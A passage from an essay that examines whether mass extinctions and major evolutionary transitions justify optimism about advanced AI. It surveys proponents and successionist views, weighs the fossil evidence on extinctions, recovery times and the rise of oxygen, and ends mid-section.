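# Can deep evolutionary history show that major transitions turn out benign?

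## The argument and the people who make it

The argument from deep history is that past upheavals in the history of life turned out well, so the AI transition will too. The AI transition is the period in which machines come to match and then outdo humans at most kinds of thinking, along with whatever effects this has on human society. The comparison is appealing because some past catastrophes led to outcomes that people now consider good. For example, an asteroid killed the big dinosaurs, mammals spread into the space they left, and humans descend from some of those mammals.

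Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Life had appeared by 3.5 billion years ago, perhaps much earlier, and for most of its history since then it consisted of single microscopic cells. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen, a waste product of photosynthetic bacteria, began to build up in the air. Complex cells, which have a nucleus and internal compartments, left fossils by about 1.6 billion years ago. Animals appeared within the last 600 million years or so. The five large mass extinctions all came after that, at about 445, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago, and the most recent wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old.

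A mass extinction is a geologically short interval in which an unusually large share of species worldwide dies out. A major transition is something else: a change in which units that once reproduced alone become parts of a larger unit, or in which heredity gains a new medium. The theoretical biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out a list of such changes in a 1995 review article in *Nature*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, summarises their idea in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the tenth chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*. Entities that could copy themselves independently end up able to reproduce only as a whole. They divide the labour, and a new way of storing and passing on information grows up to support the larger unit. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted eight transitions:

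1. Replicating molecules formed populations inside compartments, the forerunners of cells.
2. Separate replicators joined up into chromosomes.
3. RNA, which had served as both gene and enzyme, gave way to DNA for storage and protein for chemical work.
4. Cells without a nucleus (prokaryotes, such as bacteria) gave rise to cells with one (eukaryotes).
5. Asexual clones gave rise to sexual populations.
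6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi, whose cells specialise.
7. Solitary individuals gave rise to colonies in which some castes do not breed, as with ants.
8. Primate societies gave rise to human societies, with language.

Agüera y Arcas concedes that the top three are speculative, since they break the origin of life into stages that biologists can only guess at. Szathmáry and others have since revised the list, for instance by adding the step in which cells took in the ancestors of chloroplasts, which made plants possible. The list includes no mass extinctions. Talk of "upheavals" therefore conflates mass extinctions, in which much of the living world died, with events in which organisms combined, and lessons from one may not apply to the other.

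### The argument, step by step

Proponents tend to offer the argument in pieces. Assembled in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. The history of life contains a number of great upheavals, both mass extinctions and major transitions.
2. These upheavals disrupted or destroyed incumbents, the organisms that were dominant when the trouble began, and an observer on the scene would have had good reason to dread them.
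3. They nevertheless led, in the end, to a better world than the one before.
4. So upheavals of this kind tend to turn out well.
5. The arrival of advanced AI is an upheaval of this kind.
6. So the AI transition will probably turn out well, however alarming it looks from the inside.

The argument's form is respectable. Insurers and doctors routinely reason from track records, and the conclusion is only probabilistic. But the argument depends heavily on the word "better" in premise 3, which people interpret in at least four ways.

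The clearing version of the argument holds that disaster makes room for new species. National Geographic's *How apocalypses paved the way for humans (and terror birds)* (2020) is a popular account of how mass extinctions eliminate life but also helped to trigger the creation of new species. Biologists call a burst of new species from one group a radiation. An essay in The Conversation explains how one might work. With the dinosaurs gone, the first mammalian predators only had to hunt as well as their competitors, so clumsy early designs had time to improve. The essay calls this "creative destruction" and maintains that life "thrives on adversity". Neither piece is about AI, and applying the reasoning to AI puts humans in the position of the dinosaurs. The biology is also disputed. Scientific American reported on a study in which some of the greatest radiations followed no mass extinction,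 and some extinctions opened no new space.

A ratchet version of the argument leaves disasters aside and rests on a continuing rise in complexity and cooperation. In *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, the podcaster Daniel Faggella summarises his guest's view that cooperation and merging drive evolution toward greater complexity and deeper interdependence. Robert Wright argued for such a trend in *Nonzero* (1999), and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued against one in *Wonderful Life*.

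The coexistence version, probably the most comforting of the four, is that older forms persist beside new ones. Bacteria are still here two billion years after complex cells appeared, so on this view humans may expect to still be here after AI appears.

The cosmic version of the argument does not include that promise. In it, the universe as a whole gains, whatever happens to the incumbents. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* includes the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that the Google co-founder Larry Page argued in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the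 Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace the human species.

These versions conflict, so they can't be combined into a single reassurance. The clearing version depends on the incumbents disappearing, but in the coexistence version they survive, so the extinction of the dinosaurs supports the first and counts against the second. In the cosmic version, a transition can turn out well even if humans go extinct. Anyone who offers all of these versions has to say which past transition the AI transition will resemble.

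### Three proponents

John M. Smart (2026), president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, comes closest to asserting the whole argument. His essay, part of a study of human resilience in the AI age, describes life as a stack of networks, starting with chemical and genetic networks, followed by complex cells, multicellular bodies, nervous systems, human culture and technology, and now self-improving AI. He argues that each new layer brought orders of magnitude more speed, complexity and adaptiveness. The older leading networks "don't disappear", he writes, but reorganise their relationships in ways that benefit the whole ecosystem. This combines the ratchet and coexistence versions of the argument, and Smart concludes that all this "should be a source of comfort, not fear".

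Smart also offers a mechanism. He distinguishes evolution, which is creative and unpredictable, from development, which is constrained and repeatable like an embryo's growth, and he classes the great transitions as development. He argues that selection favours safe AI because rogue or hallucinating systems are useless to the emerging network. He says people are domesticating their machines as they once did animals, by retiring the ones that do not fit. He expects some dismay in the next few years and then, by the end of the decade, the power to make a far better world. He predicts that in ten years people will look back approvingly on 2026 as the year many of them noticed that a new symbiosis had begun.

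Smart's essay offers less reassurance about humans than it seems to. He writes that life's networks have always been immortal, but adds in parentheses "not individuals, not species", which excludes both individual people and humanity. His domestication analogy also has a problem, since people were more intelligent than the wolves and cattle they domesticated, and Smart himself holds that biological humans are no longer the smartest entities on Earth. He doesn't discuss mass extinctions, and he cites no evidence about any other planet for his claim that the same development is "surely occurring" on Earth-like planets everywhere.

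Richard Sutton is a different case, although people often name him in the same breath. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward, and a winner of the Turing Award. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, asked him about succession, the passing of power from humans to a successor. Sutton gave four steps:

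1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to digital intelligence, or to augmented humans, is inevitable. His four steps don't address whether it will be good, and he acknowledges that the possibilities include "less good outcomes, bad outcomes". But he encourages people to "think positively". In his view, understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science and would open a new stage for the universe. Dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed entities. This new stage is a shift from replication to design. People can make children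 without understanding how a child's mind works, whereas designers understand what they design and can alter it at will. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of bringing this about, and that they can choose whether to see AIs as offspring or as strangers.

This is the cosmic version of the argument, used to support an attitude. It could hardly support a forecast, because nobody was there to suffer when dust became stars. Sutton told Patel that how people feel about change depends on how good they find the present, which he thinks is "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that one would want to know which kind to expect before agreeing to it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good but said they should also recognise their limits, and he later added that change should be voluntary. The only displaced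 population he mentioned was the Neanderthals, whom he described as giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. In fact they were a separate branch of the human family, which interbred with ours to a small extent and then died out.

Of the three, Agüera y Arcas knows the biology best and promises the least. He argues in the Antikythera chapter that AI is a major transition in the full sense, a symbiosis of humans and electronics that produces more powerful predictors than either, and he counts farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution among the earlier transitions. He accepts that old forms have coexisted with new ones, since eukaryotes did not replace bacteria and social insects did not replace solitary ones. But he also writes that "dependency is vulnerability". His example is an electromagnetic pulse, the burst from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that destroys electronics. He says it would not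 matter to the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can walk naked into the jungle and come out three days later with food. The United States of 1924, where only half of households had electricity, would have coped. Today mass death would follow quickly, because each layer of symbiosis has left people less able to live without it.

He is equally unsentimental about who gained from past transitions. Drawing on the anthropologist James C. Scott, he describes how farming damaged individual health and freedom for most of ten thousand years, and he observes that nobody considers battery chickens big winners just because there are so many of them. His chapter mentions mass die-offs only as examples of the danger when sudden change tips the planet into runaway feedback. He ranks the threat of rogue AI well below nuclear war and climate change, but he bases this on claims about AI itself, namely that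 it depends on human society even more than humans do and has no reason to compete for food or mates. He thinks recognisable humans will probably still exist in ten thousand years "if we don't mess up", but will not in ten million.

Of the three, only Smart predicts a good outcome based on the pattern, and none argues from mass extinctions to AI. That argument appears, if anywhere, in more casual discussion. *Biology don't care*, a September 2026 post on the biology blog Pharyngula, complains of AI advocates who use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way".

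### How common the view is

Estimates of the argument's popularity mostly concern a neighbouring position, successionism, which holds that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should hand over the world to it even if humans go extinct. Sigal Samuel, who wrote Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), attended "Worthy Successor", an invitation-only symposium on the subject that Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. The guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Samuel concludes that the view is not a fringe one. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, though. One of the keynote speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool, and Samuel found a range of opinion among the guests. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's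 *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, thinks that believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence", which may be compatible with Samuel's conclusion.

The labels are also imprecise. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term leaves out a larger group who reject replacement by AI but want transformed, posthuman versions of people to supplant the present species. Others would only hand over control to AI. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available, and Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. The estimate does not measure how many people trust evolution's record. The lab employee whose remark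 opens Teslo's essay called AI rule "not my preferred outcome" and accepted it because he feared that everyone might die.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that such ideas might spread regardless of their merits because thinking about AI risk is painful, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. Even if he is right, a comforting belief can still be true, and this one has to be judged by the evolutionary record.

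### The Panglossian view

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the ratchet version two decades before the current argument over AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he called it the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. It holds that evolution's past record of success gives good grounds for expecting evolution, "whether biological, memetic, or technological", to keep leading in desirable directions. Bostrom grants that the record shows a trend toward complexity, knowledge and consciousness, and he is willing to call the trend progress.

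Bostrom makes two objections. The first is that the progress may have been luck, a worry strengthened by the fact that only a planet where things went well has anyone on it to look back. The second is that even a trend with solid causes can end, or can continue in a direction nobody would want, even towards a highly complex world with no one in it to enjoy it. Bostrom does not predict that outcome. He recommends agnosticism, a modest position that is still enough to remove the comfort Smart finds.

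Pessimists can also use the fossil record. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* starts from Georges Cuvier, the anatomist who used mammoth remains to show that extinction happens, and treats the history of extinctions as a reason to worry about AI. A defender of the argument from deep history has to establish three things to draw an optimistic conclusion from the same record.

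The argument requires that the past outcomes were good, which depends partly on what the extinctions and transitions did and how long recovery took, and partly on whose good counts. The record also has to be a fair sample of upheavals, including those that left no one to describe them; otherwise premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. Finally, AI has to belong to the same class of events. An asteroid, a merger of two cells and a technology that people build on purpose within a few decades have very little in common, so the defender needs to say which features of the old cases produced their good results and why AI should share them.

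## What fossils and rocks show about mass extinctions and the rise of oxygen

Any judgement of how the mass extinctions turned out has to start with fossil counts. Most of these counts are of marine fossils, because shells settle into mud and turn to stone far more often than the bones of land animals do. To measure an extinction, palaeontologists divide the past into intervals and calculate what share of the groups found in each interval never appears again. They usually count genera rather than species, because the soft parts and colours that separate species rarely fossilise. A genus is the rank above species; lions and tigers, for example, belong to the same genus.

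The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski spent 20 years in the library listing the first and last known fossils of marine genera. Researchers now mostly use the Paleobiology Database, a shared online catalogue of more than 1.5 million fossil finds. *Forty years later* (Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill, 2023) reviews what such data can support. The fossil record is patchy, so the last known member of a genus nearly always lived before the actual last one. This makes a sudden die-off look like a gradual decline, which is called the Signor–Lipps effect. Fossils are also grouped into long time intervals, from under one million years to almost 20 million. The last interval of the Triassic may have lasted seven million years, but the loss of oxygen from the seas at its end seems to have taken only about 50,000. Averaging the deaths over the whole interval makes the extinction look about a hundred times slower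 than it was.

The fossil sample is also biased. In the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, the palaeontologists Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen point out that most marine fossils come from species that were widespread, numerous and hard-shelled and lived in shallow water. Some apparent extinctions also aren't real. In *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* (2025), Hatfield, Allen and colleagues describe species that seem to vanish because their descendants changed enough to be given a new name, and others that disappear from the rocks and reappear much later.

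Even so, the broad pattern holds up well. Two researchers rechecked the entries for 941 trilobite genera in Sepkoski's list and found errors in 70% of them, but the corrected curve was almost indistinguishable from the old one. Separate teams also used two very different methods to correct for gaps, each on a different database, and found peaks of extinction at the same times.

There is less support for the idea that the five famous extinctions form a class of their own. Extinctions come in a continuous range of sizes, and some Cambrian intervals had higher proportional extinction rates than any of the five. Marshall and colleagues think a case can be made for any number of mass extinctions from one to about a dozen. This makes it hard to reason from the track record of mass extinctions, because nobody can say how many cases it includes.

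### The end-Permian and end-Cretaceous losses

Popular accounts usually give losses as a percentage of species, which is a step further from the evidence because researchers infer it from losses of genera instead of counting species directly. The estimate depends on how extinctions were distributed among genera, since a genus disappears only when all its species do. Losing half of all genera would take far more species extinctions if they happened at random than if they were concentrated in vulnerable genera.

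The end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, ranks as the worst on every list. Most researchers blame huge volcanic eruptions in present-day Siberia, which released enough carbon dioxide and other gases to heat the planet and acidify the oceans. *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, 2011) gives losses of 56% of genera and 96% of species. The 96% is the commonly repeated figure, but it is only the upper limit of an older estimate.

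Stanley (2016), in *Estimates of the magnitudes of major marine mass extinctions in earth history*, estimated that about 81% of marine species died out in the end-Permian extinction. He subtracted the species that would have died out anyway, corrected for gaps in the fossil record that make some extinctions look earlier than they were, and allowed for the clustering of extinctions. He also found that the higher estimates had wrongly combined the end-Permian extinction with an earlier one in the Middle Permian.

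If 81% of species went extinct rather than 96%, nearly five times as many survived. About 90 orders and more than 220 families of marine animals came through, with a great variety of body forms. In Morton (2017), *Downgrading the Great Dying*, Stanley says the end-Permian extinction "wasn't nearly the end of the world". In the same article, David Bottjer, a palaeontologist outside the study, calls the correction significant but not enormous. Defenders of the argument from deep history sometimes rely on the idea that life came back from almost nothing, which is false if Stanley is right.

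The marine extinctions took about 61,000 years, according to estimates in *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies*, and those among the four-legged animals of South Africa's Karoo Basin took about a million. Of 41 genera of therapsids, the group that includes the ancestors of mammals, only three are known to have survived, although the fossil record is incomplete and a few more probably did. Researchers disagree about how severe the losses were elsewhere on land. Fossils from China show a thriving ecosystem just 75,000 years after the event, and some doubt that land life suffered a mass extinction at all.

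The end-Cretaceous extinction is easier to explain. An asteroid hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago. The impact and the fires that followed threw dust, soot and sulphate droplets into the air, which blocked sunlight. The planet cooled sharply, and photosynthesis largely stopped. Hatfield and colleagues repeat the standard estimate that 40% of genera and 76% of species died. Stanley's method lowers this estimate as well. Marshall and colleagues note that by his figures, only the end-Permian extinction passes the 75% threshold some biologists use to define a mass extinction.

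### How long recovery takes

In 2000 James Kirchner and Anne Weil compared when extinction peaked with when new groups appeared fastest. They found a lag of about ten million years, which was about the same after small extinctions as after large ones. "It doesn't matter how big the extinction is," Weil told the Duke Chronicle in *Extinction finding contests paradigm* (2000).

In *Explanation for Delayed Recovery after Mass Extinction Events*, a post about a 2019 study of this delay, one of the researchers rejects the idea that life springs back, refills the niches and carries on, with mammals in place of dinosaurs. Earlier explanations mostly attributed the delay to a damaged environment. The 2019 study, which the University of Texas at Austin describes in *Evolution imposes speed limit on recovery after mass extinctions* (2019), instead attributes it to evolution itself. The researchers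 tracked foraminifera, single-celled plankton with intricate shells, after the asteroid impact. The variety of shell forms recovered first, and the number of species followed. On this account, the survivors have to evolve new ways of living before there are roles for more species.

Ten million years is a rule of thumb for recovery, and some groups took longer. Land vertebrates may have needed 30 million years after the end-Permian extinction. Even ten million years is more than thirty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, or about 400,000 human generations. Every creature alive during those years lived in a world with fewer kinds of life than before the extinction. People who call the outcome good are judging it from after the recovery.

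"Recovery" also refers only to the number of groups. Bush, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the integrated analysis of the magnitude, selectivity, and biotic effects…*, measured how the mix of marine animals shifted during extinctions and recoveries. They found that recoveries shaped the mix as much as extinctions did, with new genera sometimes moving it back towards its old composition and sometimes pushing it further away.

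### Testing creative destruction

The clearing version of the argument works only if the deaths brought about the burst of new life, not just if life eventually recovered. The mild form of this idea, creative destruction, is that extinctions have often allowed other groups to diversify. The strong form is that a large evolutionary radiation requires a mass extinction first.

Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and Budd, in *Impacts of speciation and extinction measured by an evolutionary decay clock* (2020), tested the idea on more or less the whole fossil record of complex life. They used 1,273,254 finds of 171,231 species from the Paleobiology Database, including animals, plants and single-celled organisms, and analysed them in steps of one million years. A stricter version of the data included only finds that experts had identified to species, which left 137,779 species in 64 phyla, the broadest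 groupings of body plans.

Their machine-learning method builds a map of which species lived at the same time. The program begins by giving every species a random position in a space with 16 dimensions. It then draws pairs of species, half of which lived at the same time and half of which did not, and predicts the chance that each pair overlapped from the distance *d* between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

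Here *a* is a constant that the program learns, and its value is about 12. Two species that far apart have a predicted 50% chance of having coexisted, and closer species have a higher chance. After each batch of 20,000 pairs, the program shifts the positions slightly to improve its predictions, and it repeats this 50,000 times. Species that coexisted end up close together, and a catastrophe leaves a visible break between the species before and after it. The sharpest break is at the end of the Permian.

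The main result doesn't depend on the map, though. To compare extinctions with radiations, the researchers simply worked out what percentage of species entered and left the record in each million-year step. A reader who distrusts machine learning can set it aside and still have the finding. Among the most disruptive 5% of steps they identified twelve mass extinctions, fifteen "mass radiations" of comparable size, and two events that were both at once. These are some of them:

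| Million years ago | Event | Species leaving | Species entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 541 | Start of the Cambrian | 12% | 87% |
| 358 | Start of the Carboniferous | 25% | 67% |
| 252 | End-Permian extinction | 73% | 19% |
| 251 | Start of the Triassic | 23% | 52% |
| 247 | Middle Triassic | 30% | 61% |
| 66 | End-Cretaceous extinction | 55% | 29% |
| 56 | Start of the Eocene | 19% | 51% |

The researchers then matched each event with its closest mirror image, the event whose percentages were most nearly reversed. If big extinctions set off equally big radiations, these pairs should be close together in time, but most are not. The closest match for the end-Permian extinction is the start of the Carboniferous, more than 100 million years earlier. The overall correlation was weak (0.20, where 1 would be perfect) and could easily have arisen by chance. The two largest radiations came when life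 moved into new territory, as animals diversified in the Cambrian seas and as plants and animals spread across the land in the Carboniferous. The end-Permian extinction is the notable exception, with two large radiations in the five million years after it.

If recovery lags an extinction by ten million years, the extinction could be the entire cause of a radiation that doesn't closely follow it. The published list of events allows a rough check. Four of the twelve mass extinctions were followed by a mass radiation within ten million years, including the end-Cretaceous, whose radiation falls barely inside that limit. Fifteen radiations scattered at random over the same 541 million years would produce about three such cases. So the list doesn't show a delayed link either, at least among the very largest events.

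The dating is a more serious problem. The researchers did not correct for uncertain dates or uneven preservation. If geologists can date a fossil only to a particular interval, the researchers count it as present from the interval's first year to its last, so first appearances will cluster at the starts of intervals and disappearances at the ends. Most of the events on the list fall on such boundaries. Marshall and colleagues also point out that steps of one million years are too fine to detect a slow crisis. The Late Devonian extinction barely registers in the study, although it is among the worst by other measures.

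These faults could make a connection harder to see, but they probably wouldn't hide one that held every time. So the strong form of creative destruction looks false. The mild form, that extinction has sometimes helped, remains plausible.

Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues also reverse the phrase, writing of "destructive creation". They measured how long the species alive at one time take to shrink to a tenth of all living species, and found an average of 18.6 million years. Radiations speed this up as extinctions do, because many new species make the existing ones a smaller share of the total. This is arguably the more relevant half of the paper for a debate about AI, since AI would arrive as a newcomer. But in the Late Ordovician radiation, about 460 million years ago, most of the incumbents ended up in a minority without going extinct. Newcomers made up 53% of all species, while those that dropped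 out of the record made up only 11%. The start of the Cambrian may have been harsher. Newcomers made up 87% of species then, so the 12% that dropped out could have been nearly all of the incumbents.

Another reason to doubt that life needs disasters to clear the way is that clearing helps only where habitats are full, and the seas may rarely have been. In *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots*, Cermeño, García-Comas and colleagues (2022) modeled how marine invertebrates diversified as continents moved and seas warmed and cooled. In the version that best matched the fossils, less than 2% of the shallow seas were close to the maximum diversity they could support. If this is right, the sea nearly always had room for new genera without the old ones dying first. The model doesn't cover land, where the best example of creative destruction comes from.

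### Mammals after the dinosaurs

Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, but none from that time is known to have grown much bigger than a badger. After the dinosaurs died out, mammals evolved into horses, whales, bats and people. Fossils from Corral Bluffs in Colorado, which Tyler Lyson and colleagues described in 2019, show how quickly this change began. Within about 100,000 years of the asteroid impact, the number of mammal species there had doubled, and the largest were nearly as big as any from before. By 300,000 years, the largest had tripled in weight. This sequence strongly suggests that the loss of the dinosaurs contributed to the mammals' growth and diversification.

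Critics of the simple story answer that mammals had begun to diversify early. Some Jurassic and Cretaceous species could glide, swim or dig, and one ate young dinosaurs. Christine Janis and colleagues (2025) studied the ends of limb bones from western North America and found that mammals were already moving from the trees to the ground in the last few million years before the impact. Molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences into time, put the origins of the living groups even earlier. But Budd and Mann (2020), in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, warn that these clocks can systematically overestimate ages. Groups that survive to the present tend to have begun with an unusually fast burst of evolution, and a clock that doesn't account for the burst will spread the changes over too many years. Budd and Mann studied the first animals, but estimates for early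 mammals may well have the same problem.

An early start for mammals does little to weaken the causal claim, because they could have been varied but still limited to small sizes. Whether dinosaurs were already declining matters more. If they were, mammals might have replaced them on land even without an asteroid, and the claim would be weaker.

Fabien Condamine and colleagues (2021) modelled six dinosaur families and concluded that diversity had been falling for about ten million years before the impact. More recent work points the other way. Christopher Dean and colleagues (2025) analysed about 8,000 North American fossils from the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous, and separated how widely dinosaurs lived from how likely people are to find their fossils. The area dinosaurs occupied stayed steady, but the chance of finding them fell because less rock of the right age is exposed. Later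 in 2025, Andrew Flynn and colleagues reported that a rich and distinctive set of dinosaurs lived in New Mexico in the last few hundred thousand years before the impact. Hatfield and colleagues add that the apparent decline in North America depends partly on how coarsely researchers divide time. The evidence now leans against a decline before the impact, although most of it comes from one continent.

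The extinction of the dinosaurs is the strongest case for creative destruction, because healthy dinosaurs would probably have kept mammals small for a long time. But it is a single case, and it benefited the descendants of a few survivors. Mammals lost many species, as did every other major group.

### Where the asteroid struck

The mammals' good fortune may have depended on where the asteroid landed. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, asked what would have happened if the same asteroid, about nine kilometres across, had hit somewhere else. In their account, most of the damage came from hydrocarbon-rich rocks at the impact site, which the heat turned into soot that rose into the stratosphere and blocked sunlight. They used a climate model to estimate how much cooling different amounts of soot would cause, then mapped where rocks of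 that era held enough hydrocarbons to cause a mass extinction. These areas covered only about 13% of the Earth's surface. Anywhere else, they argue, the cooling would have been too mild for a mass extinction, and the dinosaurs could have survived.

Paul Chodas, who manages NASA's centre for tracking near-Earth objects, told National Geographic (2017) that the paper finally quantifies how unlucky the dinosaurs were and how lucky humans' ancestors were. But Sean Gulick, who helped lead a 2016 project that drilled into the crater, told ScienceAlert that there was little evidence of enough organic matter at the site to make so much soot. Kaiho and Oshima had based their soot figures on rock layers in Haiti, some distance from the crater. Other researchers think that sulphate and dust did much of the cooling. If so, the map of deadly impact sites would be different.

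So the 13% figure shouldn't be given much weight. The role of chance is harder to dismiss, because the asteroid could just as easily have missed. An outcome that depended on where the asteroid happened to land is poor support for the claim that upheavals *tend* to turn out well.

### The rise of oxygen

Like technologies, a few ancient upheavals came from some members of the living world rather than from outside forces such as asteroids and volcanoes. Cyanobacteria caused the biggest of these biological upheavals. These microbes evolved a form of photosynthesis that uses water, which is nearly everywhere, so they spread through the oceans and gave off oxygen as waste.

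Geologists can date the rise of oxygen from several kinds of rock. Oxygen rusts iron, and rust-coloured sediments and iron-rich fossil soils first become common after the rise. Sulphate minerals, which need oxygen to form in quantity, reappear after a gap of about 900 million years. The strongest evidence comes from sulphur isotopes, atoms of sulphur that differ slightly in weight. Most natural processes sort these isotopes strictly by weight, but ultraviolet light acting on volcanic gases sorts them in an unusual pattern. That pattern reaches the rocks only if the air holds less than about a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen. It is found in rocks older than about 2.4 billion years but not in those younger than about 2.3 billion.

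Kopp, Kirschvink and colleagues (2005), in *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth*, think oxygen-making microbes caused the Makganyene glaciation, an ice age, known from South African rocks, in which ice may have reached the tropics. They doubt the older traces of such microbes, some of which go back 2.8 billion years or more, and note that reliable signs of oxygen appear just before the ice age. The young sun was only about 70% as bright as it is now, so something must have kept the early Earth from freezing, and methane is a good candidate because it traps heat very well. As the same group explain in *A Paleoproterozoic origin of oxygenic photosynthesis*, oxygen would have destroyed the methane in a geologically short time. The planet cooled, and the spreading ice reflected more sunlight, which cooled it further. In Caltech's *Red Earth, White Earth, Green Earth, Black Earth*, Joseph Kirschvink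 describes a scenario in which the freeze lasted tens of millions of years and may have come close to ending life for good.

Timing is the main support for the idea that cyanobacteria set off the glaciation, and also its weak point. Kopp and colleagues put the glaciation at 2.3 to 2.2 billion years ago. Ashley Gumsley and colleagues (2017) later moved it back to about 2.43 billion, which is still close to the first rise of oxygen. But there were several ice ages in that period, and some chemists see traces of oxygen in rocks from before any of them. If cyanobacteria had already been producing oxygen for a hundred million years or more, the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis can't have set off the freeze on its own. Something else, perhaps a drop in the volcanic gases that had been removing the oxygen, must have determined when it built up in the air.

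There is hardly any direct evidence that the rise of oxygen killed microbes in huge numbers, although popular accounts often call it the "oxygen catastrophe" and describe the poisoning of nearly everything alive. Mass death is plausible, because oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it and most microbes had never been exposed to it. But microbes leave few fossils, and those fossils rarely reveal the species. Palaeontologists can identify mass extinctions only in the last 540 million years or so, for which they have shells to count. Oxygen may also have risen slowly enough for many microbes to adapt or retreat, and the deep sea stayed almost free of it for more than a billion years afterwards. Descendants of those that did still live in mud, hot springs and the human gut.

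The closest evidence to a measured die-off dates from about 2.05 billion years ago, when oxygen levels fell back after their earlier rise. Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues (2019) studied the oxygen in barite crystals from Canada's Belcher Islands and inferred that productivity, the rate at which living things make organic matter, collapsed at that time. Organisms would have starved, probably for lack of nutrients, so the collapse is little evidence of whether rising oxygen poisoned organisms several hundred million years earlier.

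The uncertainty keeps both pessimists and optimists about AI from citing the rise of oxygen as clear support. There is no proof that the new way of life caused mass deaths among existing organisms, but the extent of the harm is unknown and may have included a frozen planet. The benefits were real, since animals and people need oxygen, but they came slowly. Complex cells left no clear fossils until some 800 million years after oxygen began to build up, and animals took another billion years to appear. The cyanobacteria did well and are still among the most abundant organisms in the sea.

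### Forests and the Late Devonian

Plants may have caused a smaller version of the same thing. During the Devonian they evolved deep roots and formed the first forests. Roots break up rock and release nutrients, and rivers carried these to the sea, where they could have fed enormous blooms of algae. Rotting algae use up the oxygen in the water. Reefs collapsed around 372 million years ago, and about 13 million years later a second crisis wiped out the last placoderms, armoured fish that had been among the top predators.

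Many geologists think volcanoes and a changing climate also contributed to the extinction, but how much each contributed is unsettled. Marshall and colleagues find some evidence in the timing of the losses that forests played a part. Even after correction for gaps in the fossil record, the losses are spread over several intervals, which would fit a gradual change from bare land to forest better than a single sudden event. The forests persisted, so the land did not return to its earlier state. Land animals, including humans, have benefited greatly from them, but the reef builders and placoderms did not.

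### What these records measure

Diversity is the easiest thing to measure, so "recovery" usually means that the number of genera has returned to its earlier level. It needn't mean that anything else has. The end-Ordovician extinction removed about half of all genera, but the Harvard palaeontologist Andrew Knoll says in Harvard Magazine's *Ranking Extinctions by Ecological Impact* that a reef afterwards still looked "tolerably like" one from before. After the end-Permian extinction, the communities that eventually formed were substantially different. Skeletons record body plans, and the chemistry of rocks gives a rough idea of productivity. But a count of genera doesn't show whether the animals in them had lives worth living, which is often what "better" means in the argument from deep history.

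Fossils also cannot show what would have happened without an extinction, which we would need to know to judge whether it turned out well. The nearest substitute is a model. When Cermeño and colleagues removed the Late Devonian extinction from theirs, the seas before the end of the Permian held two to three times as many genera as in the full simulation. On that evidence, the extinction was a loss for marine diversity that lasted around 100 million years.

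The model is a limited test because it removes genera without regard to what they were and leaves out evolutionary inventions, such as new ways of hunting or moving. It could never produce a case like the mammals, where the extinction of one particular group let another become something new. Defenders of creative destruction can fairly object to that, but they have no simulation of a Cenozoic with dinosaurs either, so they can't show that the world after the asteroid is better than the one that would have existed without it.

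## What became of the parts and the older forms in major transitions

Incumbents in a mass extinction either die out or survive into a changed world, but in a major transition they can also become parts of something larger. Optimists find this reassuring because joining looks like cooperation, and they add that many bacteria never joined anything and still exist. Testing either point requires examining how transitions affected the smaller units.

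### How separate units become one

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two requirements for a major transition. The parts must lose the ability to reproduce independently, and conflict among them must be low enough that biologists can treat the larger whole as a single organism. Many cooperative groups fall short, including human societies, which meet neither requirement. Slime mould cells gather into a fruiting body in harsh conditions, but they can also live singly for many generations.

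A transition involves four changes:

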